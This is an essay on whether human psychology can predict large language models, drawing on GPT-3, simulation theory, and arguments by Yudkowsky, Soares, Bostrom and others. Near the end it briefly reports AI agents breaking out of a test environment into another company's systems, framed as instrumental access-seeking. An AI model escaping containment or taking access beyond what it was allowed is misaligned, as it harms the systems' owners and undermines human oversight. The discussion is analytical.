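# Can human psychology predict the behaviour of large language models? The case of GPT-3 and its successors

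## What it means to predict a language model from human psychology

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. They write by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Because they learn mostly from human writing, their output often reads as if someone with beliefs and feelings had written it.

People predict one another mostly by working out what the other person believes and wants, which philosophers call folk psychology. A related method, empathic inference, is to imagine oneself in the other person's position and see what one would do. These methods may work because people share the same motives and the same kind of brain. If that is the whole explanation, the methods should fail on a language model, which has no body and no evolutionary history. But a model trained on an enormous amount of human text might have learned enough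 of the patterns in human behaviour for the methods to work anyway. GPT-3 was an early model on which many people could test this.

### GPT-3 and next-token prediction

GPT-3 was made by OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of different sizes and called the largest GPT-3. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens of text. A token is a word or part of a word. For example, "preposterous" might be split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous" (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix, a second web collection 22%, two collections of books 16% and English Wikipedia 3%.

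At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This was the original GPT-3's only training objective; nobody trained it to answer questions, be polite or hold a point of view. Brown and colleagues got it to translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic by putting an instruction or a few worked examples into the prompt (the text the model continues). Human evaluators also had difficulty telling its news articles from ones people had written.

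*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a researcher then at Conjecture, includes a prompt in which a questioner asks for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the reply breaks off after "Ok, the integer is". The original GPT-3 spreads its probability fairly evenly over the possible numbers, with 42 slightly more likely, perhaps because the Douglas Adams joke is so common online.

To turn this distribution into an answer, software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield 17 on one occasion and 80 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three continuations have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature 1. At 0.5 these become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and at 2 about 42%, 32% and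 26%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 100%.

The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has about a 1% chance of appearing word for word. Forecasters therefore usually predict the gist of an answer, or a choice among fixed options. For multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues compared how probable the model made each option instead of sampling an answer. "The model's answer" can thus mean one draw, the most probable option or the whole distribution, and forecasters have to specify which they are predicting.

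The prompt also determines what kind of text the model is continuing, which can matter more than the question in it. One of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a sentence. A language model cannot tell that the sentence ends there, so it puts some probability on words that would carry the text further, which are good continuations but count as errors. When Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank and put several examples in front, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, but with only one example it fell to 72.5%. The lower scores therefore reflect the format as well as what GPT-3 could do with a passage.

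### Base models, assistants and the name "GPT-3"

The original GPT-3 was a base model, which is a model trained on text alone. A base model may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions, since many documents are lists of questions. It will also write as whatever speaker the text calls for, so the model is distinct from the characters it writes.

Developers change this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, the examples show people's requests and good responses to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a predictor learns which ones they prefer, and training then rewards the model for outputs that the predictor scores highly. The result is usually an assistant, a helpful character that the model plays whenever a user talks to it.

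OpenAI trained GPT-3 further with human feedback and called the resulting models InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3.

Tuning changes much more than how helpful a model is. *Mysteries of mode collapse* found that a tuned version, text-davinci-002, was especially likely to answer 97 to the random-number prompt. Small changes to the prompt usually didn't change the most likely answer, but an entirely different prompt often produced a new one, with a probability anywhere from about 10% to 70%. When the prompt described rolling a fair die, the most likely answer was the highest number. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, the distribution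 was relatively flat.

Published studies often use "GPT-3" for any of these models. OpenAI sold access to them under the following names, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives the approximate sizes of the untuned ones.

| Name in OpenAI's service | Training after the base stage | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie | None | About 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters |
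| davinci | None | 175 billion parameters; the GPT-3 of the 2020 paper |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Instruction tuning | An early instruction-following version |
| text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | OpenAI later classed 002 as GPT-3.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Also GPT-3.5 |

Even heavy users have been wrong about how a GPT-3 model was trained. *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002 to RLHF. Dozens of people heard this explanation over several months, and none objected. Several credible sources then reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, and the post now opens with a correction. When a study reports a result for "GPT-3", it is worth checking which model the experimenters used before drawing conclusions about what text prediction alone produces.

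Researchers can no longer check by rerunning the experiment, so what they learn about GPT-3 itself now has to come mostly from the published record. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that davinci and the text-davinci models would go offline on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page later scheduled davinci-002, the base model that replaced the original davinci, to shut down on 28 September 2026.

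### Resemblance, forecasting and vocabulary

Arguments about whether a model is "like a person" tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the model's responses resemble people's, whether someone can predict those responses, and whether words like "belief" and "desire" are useful for describing the model at all.

Resemblance is the easiest to check, and it turns up in some odd places. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama-3.1, a model from Meta, for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base model came fairly close to an even spread. The tuned versions leaned heavily towards 7, which is also a favourite of people who try to pick a number at random. Asked for ten random numbers in a row, the tuned models mostly avoided repeating any, as people do, whereas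 a truly random sequence of that length typically contains about three repeats. In this respect the tuned models were more like people than the base model was, even though the base model was the one fresh from human text. (The base model's most frequent answer was also 7, by a much smaller margin, so tuning may have amplified a bias that was already there.)

A language model can resemble people closely even when their behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do. Suppose that people typically get 70 questions right on a test of 100, and that a model also gets 70. If the model's 30 mistakes are unrelated to the 30 that people make, only about 9 of them will fall on the same questions. Someone who predicts that the model will get the same questions right and wrong as people do will be correct on about 58 questions (49 that both get right and 9 that both get wrong). They would do better by predicting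 a right answer every time, which would be correct on 70.

The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. Chang and Bergen, who surveyed more than 250 studies, report that performance on broad benchmarks is fairly consistent for a model of a given size and design, but responses to particular inputs are not. Slight changes in wording can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

A language model's behaviour can also be predictable without resembling human behaviour. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that the question has no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. It often gave each successive token a probability above 99%. Anyone who has seen this reply once can predict the next one, but few people would talk about insects this way. The prediction relies on experience with the model and very little on human psychology.

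The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name "intentional stance" to the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, the strategy is worth adopting where it predicts and explains well, which closely ties psychological vocabulary to forecasting. But a forecaster might do just as well with a table of word frequencies and never mention beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system observably does from claims about its underlying capacities. Performance can support describing a system "as if" it had goals or memory, but the claim that it understands anything, or is conscious, needs separate evidence. So a person can find it useful to say that a chatbot "thinks the shop is closed", and correctly predict its next message on that basis, without knowing whether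 it understands or is conscious.

### What a fair test requires

A prediction from human psychology counts as a success only if the forecaster commits to it before seeing the model's output, because it is easy to explain an answer afterwards. If a model continues a story with an angry reply to an insult, folk psychology can explain that, but it could have explained a wounded or forgiving reply about as well. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar discipline for experiments on models. The experimenter states in advance how a model with some capacity will behave differently from a model without it, and uses controls to rule out other ways of producing the same behaviour.

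The cases also have to be new to the model. A well-known experiment may appear in the training text along with the usual human results, so a human-like answer might be only recall. Keeping tests out of the training text is hard even for developers. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their benchmark questions from GPT-3's data, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They found that this had little effect on most of their benchmarks. That finding is less reassuring for psychology vignettes (short written scenarios with a question), because textbooks and articles retell the famous ones so often.

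A psychological prediction also needs a rival to be compared with, and the obvious one is that the model will write the most common continuation. Suppose a story says that Tom failed his driving test, then stops at "Tom felt". A reader who thinks about Tom's wishes will predict "disappointed", but so will someone who only knows which words tend to follow a failed test, so a correct prediction favours neither method. Now suppose the story also says that Tom was hoping to fail, because a licence would mean driving his brother to work every morning. The reader who thinks about his wishes will now predict "relieved", while the most common continuation is still "disappointed". Only cases like this, where the two methods give different predictions, can show that reasoning about beliefs and desires helps predict the model.

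Comparing psychology with the rival prediction, the "most common continuation", is informative only if a forecaster could make that prediction without a language model, for example by knowing which words usually follow the last phrase. If the term means the most probable continuation given every detail of the story, it describes what a good base model computes, and no psychological method could beat it. For assistants, it may be the wrong rival altogether. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained to interact with users are significantly worse at estimating the probabilities of text than the base models they came from. For an assistant, the prediction "it will give its usual cautious reply" is probably harder to beat.

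Sampling also limits how accurately anyone can predict a model's answers. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, nobody can predict single answers with better than 60% accuracy in the long run. It is fairer to ask forecasters for percentages and compare them with many sampled answers, recording the model version, the exact prompt and the temperature. Someone who has spent months with a model will have learned how it tends to answer, so their high score is weak evidence that human psychology predicts its behaviour unless others with the same experience but a different method do worse.

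Few studies meet all these conditions, and the available evidence is of several kinds. GPT-3's users reported what they inferred from talking to it. Psychologists gave it experiments designed for people, and other researchers altered such tests to see whether the answers held up. Later work involves forecasting a model's next answer, or how further training will change its behaviour. Other studies measure internal representations, which are patterns of activity inside a model that stand for something and that researchers can read or alter.

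## Why people can predict one another

One explanation of why people can predict one another is that they all have roughly the same mind. The main argument for this comes from evolutionary biology. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that people share the same basic mental machinery even though each has a unique combination of genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, gave a shorter version of the argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008).

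### The shared-structure argument

With a final step that connects it to prediction, the argument goes like this:

1. Much of what the mind does, such as recognising objects or cooperating with others, requires complex machinery whose parts only work together.
2. Building machinery like this takes many genes, often hundreds or thousands.
3. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes. A child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so it rarely inherits the whole of a rare combination that worked well in one parent.
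4. If the necessary genes varied a lot from person to person, hardly anyone would have the full set, and natural selection could not preserve the machinery.
5. The genes for complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal, and people of the same age and sex must have nearly the same mental design.
6. Someone with the same design as another person can use their own mind as a guide to what that person will do.

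Suppose a piece of machinery needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, independently of the others. The chance that a particular person has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. That person's children will probably not have the machinery. If a child takes each gene from one parent or the other at random, and the second parent is an ordinary member of the population, the child has a 75% chance of getting any one of the genes but only about a 6% chance of getting all ten. A species that reproduced by cloning would not have this problem. Yudkowsky's example has six genes, each with a frequency of 10%, so about one person in a million would have all six.

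The more genes the machinery depends on, the closer to universal each gene has to be. If 99% of people carry each of ten genes, about 90% of people have all ten. With a hundred such genes, only about 37% have them all.

Yudkowsky also explains how a species could get to this point. If a gene is useful only in combination with an earlier one, it gives its carriers little advantage until the earlier one is common. Complex machinery therefore builds up gradually, with each new gene relying on others that almost everyone already has. A commenter on his post objected that a second gene that does no harm on its own can spread when only 20% of the population has the first. That seems right, but it probably doesn't change the conclusion much, because the first gene becomes more useful as the second spreads, and both can keep spreading.

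People can share mental machinery even though research on heritability finds genetic differences behind many differences in personality. Heritability measures only how far genetic differences account for the differences between people. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of legs. Virtually everyone is born with two, so the number of legs has a heritability of zero, even though our genes specify it. If some mental machinery is just as universal, a study of why people differ will not detect it.

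### How much people can still differ

The argument allows much more variation than "the same mind" suggests. Stomachs all have the same layout but vary in size, shape and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides likewise expect people to vary in talents, tastes, memory and how easily they get angry, even if everyone has the same machinery for aggression.

Tooby and Cosmides also allow for differences in design between the sexes. Men and women carry almost all the same genes, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between two sets of instructions. Such a switch could in principle produce two types of personality, but they expect this to be rare, because a person does better by adapting to their circumstances than by being fixed to one strategy at conception.

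A trait can also persist in a minority because it helps only when it is rare. Predators learn to look for the most common colour of their prey, so animals of an unusual colour survive more often. Something similar might preserve a mixture of personalities. An advantage to being rare can maintain variation in a single gene, or in how strongly some mechanism responds, but here too the shuffling of genes would break up the combination of many uncommon genes that an entirely different kind of mind would need.

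Experience produces further differences. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that everyone has machinery for sexual jealousy, and that evidence of infidelity activates it. A person who has never seen such evidence may never have felt jealous. Someone who thinks their partner could easily find a more attractive mate may become jealous on slight evidence. So if two people with the same machinery have partners who come home late, one may be furious and the other may not notice.

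One commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* wrote that people may be almost identical compared with all possible minds, but vary enormously by human standards. Another wrote that perhaps 2% of people cannot recognise faces, and that this went unnoticed because they work around it and don't talk about it. Their friends presumably assumed they could recognise faces, and would have taken a failure to say hello as rudeness. Everyday predictions often depend on differences like these, since knowing that a friend is capable of jealousy isn't enough to predict whether she will be jealous on a particular evening.

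### Using one's own mind as a model

Suppose Maria wants to know how her colleague Ben will react when someone else gets the promotion he was expecting. She imagines it happening to her, notices that she feels humiliated and wants to avoid her boss, and concludes that Ben will skip the office party. This is empathic inference. Maria does not need to know how humiliation works, because her own brain produces the reaction when she imagines the circumstances.

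Yudkowsky argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that people can understand one another only by using their own brains as models. Someone might work out a theory of a car from scratch, but a brain is too complex for anyone to do that in one lifetime. Everyone has a brain very similar to the other person's, though, so they can make it behave like that one and treat the result as a hypothesis. He calls this empathy, and distinguishes it from sympathy, which is sharing the other person's feelings. A con artist needs empathy but would probably be better off without sympathy.

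According to the entry on empathic inference in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, the method takes far less work than calculating a person's reaction from the physics of their brain, but it reveals nothing about the mechanisms involved. For example, Maria may be right about Ben without knowing why humiliated people avoid their bosses.

Simulation theory is the view that people generally understand others by using their own minds as models. The rival view, often called theory-theory, is that people use general beliefs about how minds work, such as that people get upset when they lose something they were counting on. Maria would then predict Ben's absence much as she would predict that an untied boat will drift away. She could have acquired these beliefs by watching people and listening to what others say about them, perhaps starting with some innate concepts. This weakens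 Yudkowsky's claim that there is no alternative to empathy, because the adults around children already have a theory of the mind, so children don't have to work one out from scratch.

### The argument from systematic errors

In *Against simulation* (2005), the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe argued for the second view from the mistakes people make. She begins with an example from physics. When asked where an inner tube will go after it shoots off the end of a spiral slide, many people draw a path that keeps curving. If they had tested this with a toy tube and a scale model of the slide, they might have made small errors in all directions. Their errors all go the same way, which suggests they rely on a mistaken theory of motion.

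Saxe finds the same kind of error in how people think about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with yellow beads. Both watched someone move a hidden bead from the red and green dish into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. The experimenter asked the child what colour the adult thought the bead was. The right answer is that the adult doesn't know, or thinks it is red or green. The four-year-olds overwhelmingly answered that the adult thought it was red.

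This is hard to explain if the children were using their own minds as models. They would have answered "green" if they had forgotten that the adult knew less than they did, and that the adult didn't know if they had taken this into account. "Red" makes sense if they believed that people who don't know something get it wrong.

Adults make systematic mistakes too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. They claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected an even larger bias. Both groups seem to have applied a general belief that people are self-serving.

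Defenders of simulation theory can reply that the simulation works but people give it the wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this for some mistakes. For example, people often overestimate how much others know, as they would if they forgot to set aside their own knowledge. But for the beads and the married couples, she argues that defenders must also explain why the inputs are wrong in that particular way, which simulation theory alone does not do.

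Another of her examples is less convincing. She points out that Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are famous because hardly anyone expects the participants to obey as they did, and argues that the results would be less surprising if people could simulate others accurately. But someone reading about the experiment at home is not under pressure from an experimenter and may be unable to imagine that pressure, so wrong inputs to the simulation seem a reasonable explanation for the failed prediction.

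Saxe argues against the pure form of simulation theory, in which people use their own minds as models without any beliefs about how minds work. She grants that a hybrid of simulation and such beliefs could account for all the errors. Maria might use what she knows about Ben, and about proud people in general, to decide what to imagine, then use her own reactions to predict his. Such a hybrid is plausible, but it makes successful prediction weaker evidence for the shared-structure argument. If Maria is right about Ben, it might be because their brains are alike or because her beliefs about proud people are true.

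### Taking someone's perspective and asking them

If people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's position, it seems that trying harder to do so should make them more accurate. When Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described their experiments to 336 people in advance, about 68% predicted that trying harder would help and 16% that it would do harm.

The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In each, they told one group to take another person's perspective, while a control group could predict however they liked. In the first 15, the other people were strangers, and participants had to identify emotions from photographs of eyes, faces or postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or judge whether someone on video was lying. In the later experiments, participants talked briefly to a stranger or came with a romantic partner, and most had to predict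 the other person's opinions or taste in things like films, jokes and activities.

Over all 25 experiments, taking the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did try. In the first fifteen experiments, they reported making more effort to see the other person's point of view, and they took longer to answer. They also became less self-centred. In one task, a girl called Vicki puts away her violin, and her sister moves it while Vicki is out. Participants who took Vicki's perspective were less likely to expect her to look in the new place, which they knew about and she did not. But on the other tests, whatever they relied on instead of their own point of view was no more accurate.

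In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. They recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner had to predict how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners answered in ordinary conversation rather than with ratings, so the predictors still had to guess the exact numbers.

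| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error, in scale points | How many they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagined a day in their partner's life | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 | 13.53 |
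| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Choosing ratings at random would give about three exact answers, so even after ten years together, people who didn't ask did little better than chance at guessing the exact rating. (The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could easily be luck, but the increase in average error was statistically significant.) Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. The predictors could barely tell how well they were doing, and those who had imagined their partner's day thought they had got more than three times as many right as they actually had.

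These results don't refute simulation theory, because the control groups may also have been imagining themselves in the other person's position, without any instruction to do so. The experiments tested whether doing this more deliberately helped, and it didn't. Someone who wants to know what another person thinks would do better to get new information than to think harder about the information they already have.

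Some evidence also suggests that people's similarity to one another helps them predict one another. In several of the experiments, a further group had to assume that the other person felt exactly as they did. This made their predictions more self-centred but not significantly less accurate. An earlier study of married couples, which Eyal and colleagues cite, found that spouses would have predicted each other better by assuming complete agreement. That could be because of shared human nature, but it could just as well be because people tend to marry someone with similar views.

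### Structure, culture or practice

In one experiment, Eyal and colleagues asked some people to predict their partner's opinions and others to predict those of a stranger they had just met. Without special instructions, the average correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers. Strangers and partners have the same kind of brain, so the difference must come from something else, such as years of acquaintance or a similar background.

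But the test could not have shown everything that shared brain structure contributes to prediction, because its statements were about matters on which people differ, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Nobody tests whether people can predict that a stranger will pull her hand away from a hot stove, because everyone would get it right. Shared structure may make these predictions easy, while predicting someone's opinions requires information about that person.

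Knowing people's culture also helps to predict them. A visitor to a foreign country can predict that others will object if he pushes into a queue, but only if he knows that people there queue, even though the anger he expects may be universal. Experience can replace some of this knowledge. A shopkeeper may learn, without understanding why, that one customer always complains about the price and then pays it.

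The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives shared structure a larger role. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he starts from an earlier result that someone's behaviour is not enough to work out both what they want and how rational they are. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and her moves fit either explanation. Armstrong thinks people settle such questions with an evolved faculty for reading motives. In his view, it works fairly well on other people because they have similar motives and the same faculty, so people mostly agree about what someone wants.

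The same faculty leads people to see motives in the weather, the stars and the stock market. If it were weaker, people would make fewer of these mistakes but more about one another. Armstrong concludes that humans and aliens would misread each other's motives no matter how much information they had.

A commenter replied that no special faculty is necessary, because people can learn what a motive is from examples, just as they learn what a doorknob is. So could aliens, as long as they perceived and categorised the world somewhat as people do. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations that people put on behaviour. The commenter then gave the example of a new factory worker, who can learn what "flooping" means by hearing a colleague use the word when a machine makes a certain noise or a belt comes loose. With enough labelled examples, aliens could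 learn what "wants to take a walk" means too. Armstrong and the commenter may both be right, because whether motives exist in the world is a separate question from whether people can learn to predict behaviour. Even if no fact settles what the chess player wanted, an observer who has watched her lose a hundred times to her young son can predict that she will lose the next game.

For a non-human mind, it matters a great deal which of these explanations is correct. Imagine an alien with a completely different kind of brain who has lived among people for years and speaks a human language. If people predict one another mainly through shared structure, their intuitions about the alien should often be wrong, and its good command of the language could make this worse by encouraging them to trust those intuitions. If shared culture is what matters, they should be able to predict how it will behave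 in a shop or at a wedding, but not what it will do when no custom applies. (Language models, which learned from human writing, are arguably a similar case.)

If practice is enough, someone who has worked with the alien for years should be able to predict it whatever its brain is like, as long as it behaves consistently. A newcomer would do badly at first, however well they understood people. Even the experienced colleague might not be able to predict the alien in a situation unlike any they had seen it in, or to predict a second alien from somewhere else.

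## Arguments over whether this carries over to language models

Unlike the alien who has lived among people for years, a language model has never lived anywhere, but it has processed far more human writing than anyone could read. The shuffling of genes that keeps human minds alike played no part in making it, so if people can predict it, they must be relying on something other than a shared kind of brain. The question is whether learning from human writing makes a model similar enough to people for them to predict it.

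### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue against this in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict everyone who drinks in a particular bar. She has to learn each of them individually, just as a language model has to predict the next word of a particular text rather than what people write on average.

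The actress doesn't become drunk by making these predictions. Being drunk would make her worse at them, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. So if someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a model, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober. She would still be sober if she then acted out on stage what she predicted Alice would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about anger. People can predict an angry Alice by becoming a little angry themselves, because their brains have the same basic structure as hers. A model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so it can't do this and has to learn to predict angry people from scratch. They also point out that reasoning well about an uncertain event often means keeping track of several possibilities. A model might give a 60% chance to Alice shouting, 30% to her leaving and 10%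 to a sarcastic remark, whereas someone who is simply angry does one of these things. They argue that nobody should expect this kind of training to produce anything like a human mental state by default, though they don't claim that no machine could have one.

The argument is more convincing for drunkenness than for anger. Alcohol impairs most of what a brain does, so a drunk predictor would predict badly. But a state that made hostile words more likely while a model was writing an angry character wouldn't impair prediction, and would probably improve it. This doesn't settle whether such a state should be called "anger".

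Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model's human-like behaviour is a mask and that whatever lies behind it isn't very human-like at all. That claim is about what the model is like inside, but predicting a model requires a claim about what it will do. The story of the actress who plays a drunk, angry Alice partly supports using human psychology for that purpose. If the actress is good at her job, the best way to predict her performance is to think about Alice. A friend of Alice's in the audience could guess the next line, even though the actress is neither drunk nor angry. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a model which predicts angry Alice well enough can probably imitate her too.

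Their point about brains is also about how a model predicts people. That people can't use their own brains to predict a model is a further inference, and a doubtful one as long as training makes the model's words match what people would write.

What the actress is like inside matters when something interrupts the play. If the fire alarm goes off, her character Alice would stumble around looking for her coat, but the actress walks straight to the exit, so anyone still predicting what Alice would do will be wrong. The actress has her own reasons to leave because she was a person before she took the part, whereas a base model was only random numbers before its training. There may be something with strange goals behind the model's characters, or only machinery with no goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that AI systems end up with very weird preferences, but the actress argument doesn't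 establish this.

### Design, inheritance and instrumental reasons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. An artificial mind could lie far outside this cluster, since he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. He doesn't think this makes such minds impossible to predict, and suggests three ways of going about it:

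1. Design: if the designers succeeded in giving an agent a particular goal, it will pursue that goal.
2. Inheritance: if someone creates a digital mind directly from a human template, it may keep that person's motives. Bostrom's example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in detail on a computer.
3. Instrumental reasons: some things, such as continuing to exist, are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent will probably pursue them whatever else it wants.

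Knowing what developers designed an assistant to do helps somewhat in predicting its behaviour. If they trained it to give careful medical advice, a forecaster can expect it to do so, provided the training worked. This approach helps much less with a base model, which developers trained only to predict text.

Instrumental reasons are also a poor guide to a base model. A person who had to predict the contents of an unpublished manuscript as accurately as possible might phone the library that keeps it, whereas GPT-3 just continues the text. Instrumental reasons are a better guide to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*. Access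 to more systems is useful for many tasks, so someone who knew nothing about human psychology could have expected such an attempt, though probably not when or where it would happen.

Whether training on human text counts as inheritance is harder to say. It doesn't fit Bostrom's definition, because an emulation copies the machinery that produces a person's behaviour, while a language model learns from samples of that behaviour. If one engineer perfectly copied the brain of a woman who had written letters for forty years, and another trained a program on her letters, the copy and the program would probably both write a letter of condolence much as she would. But if a stranger grabbed her bag, the copy would react as she would, while the program would have no evidence of how she reacts unless her letters described something similar. A large language model has more evidence to draw on, because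 somebody has written about almost everything, but people still leave out much of what they do because it is too obvious or embarrassing to mention.

The other difficulty is that a language model, unlike an emulation of one person, is based on millions of people, many of whom disagree with each other. Suppose half the reviewers of a film loved it and half hated it. A forecaster who hasn't read any of a review should give each an even chance. Now suppose the review opens with the reviewer checking her watch, as 40% of those who hated the film would do but only 2% of those who loved it. The chance that she hated it is now 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%. A model has to do something equivalent to predict the rest of the review well, and so does a person trying to predict the model. Knowing that humans wrote the training text therefore doesn't help the forecaster much without some idea of which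 human the text sounds like.

Bostrom warns that even an emulation of a human brain might not keep the original person's motives, because copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Fine-tuning raises a similar worry for language models. A model trained on text therefore seems to inherit less from people than an emulation would, since it learns how they behave in writing and further training can alter what it learned.

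### The model and its characters

The main reply to the case against is that a language model is different from the characters it writes. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that a model can infer what the writer of a text probably believes and wants, and that these inferences can then influence how it continues the text, much as a person's intentions influence what they say. Although the model is trained only on text, it can learn to make these inferences because writers' beliefs and desires affect what they write. Andreas thought the models of the time did this unreliably.

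*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous author janus, compares a model like GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a storm develops, but they aren't the storm and have no goals. Similarly, the model determines how a text develops, and the characters are part of that text. In one story janus relates, a user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a clever one. The first answer was a poor measure of the model's knowledge because the model was continuing a text in which the speaker happened not to be very clever.

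*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, makes a related proposal to treat a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can use everyday words like "believes" for the character without applying them literally to the model. One of its examples is twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the others try to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, whereas a person with an object in mind would name the same one each time. Ordinary psychology therefore works for a single game but fails when someone regenerates the answer.

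Suppose GPT-3 is continuing a story in which Nina is sure her brother has taken her bicycle, while he knows a neighbour borrowed it. A reader will expect Nina to accuse him and her brother to deny it, and GPT-3 will quite likely write that. But it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 believes the brother took the bicycle, because the same network writes both characters' lines. Psychology can predict what the characters say because people with Nina's beliefs tend to say certain things, and training rewards the network for reproducing this pattern, whatever mechanism it uses.

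It won't fit them all the time. If Nina is a professor of mathematics, psychology predicts that she will solve a hard equation, but GPT-3 may not be able to solve it for her. The story may also break off and give way to a copyright notice, which nobody could predict from Nina's wishes. Assistants are easier in this respect, because they play roughly the same character in every conversation and users can get to know it. (A more recent theory, the persona selection model, also explains the effects of further training in terms of characters.)

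The distinction can be used to excuse a failed forecast, though. If a model doesn't behave as predicted for a kind character, the forecaster can always say that it must have been playing an unkind one. Forecasters therefore have to state in advance which character they expect the model to play, as well as how they expect it to behave.

### Prediction without shared anatomy

Dennett's intentional stance suggests why psychology might work on something with no human brain. The forecaster assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In the standard example, someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's circuits can still expect it to move its queen out of danger, by treating it as if it wants to win and sees the threat. The method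 requires the computer to play sensibly, but not to have anything like a brain.

Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that it is impractical to predict the characters in conversations with language models from the system's physical workings or from what its designers built it to do. Nobody can work through a network's calculations by hand, and knowing that it predicts text isn't enough to work out what text it will produce next. But a user can often make a good guess about the assistant's reply by supposing that it wants to help and thinks they are a beginner.

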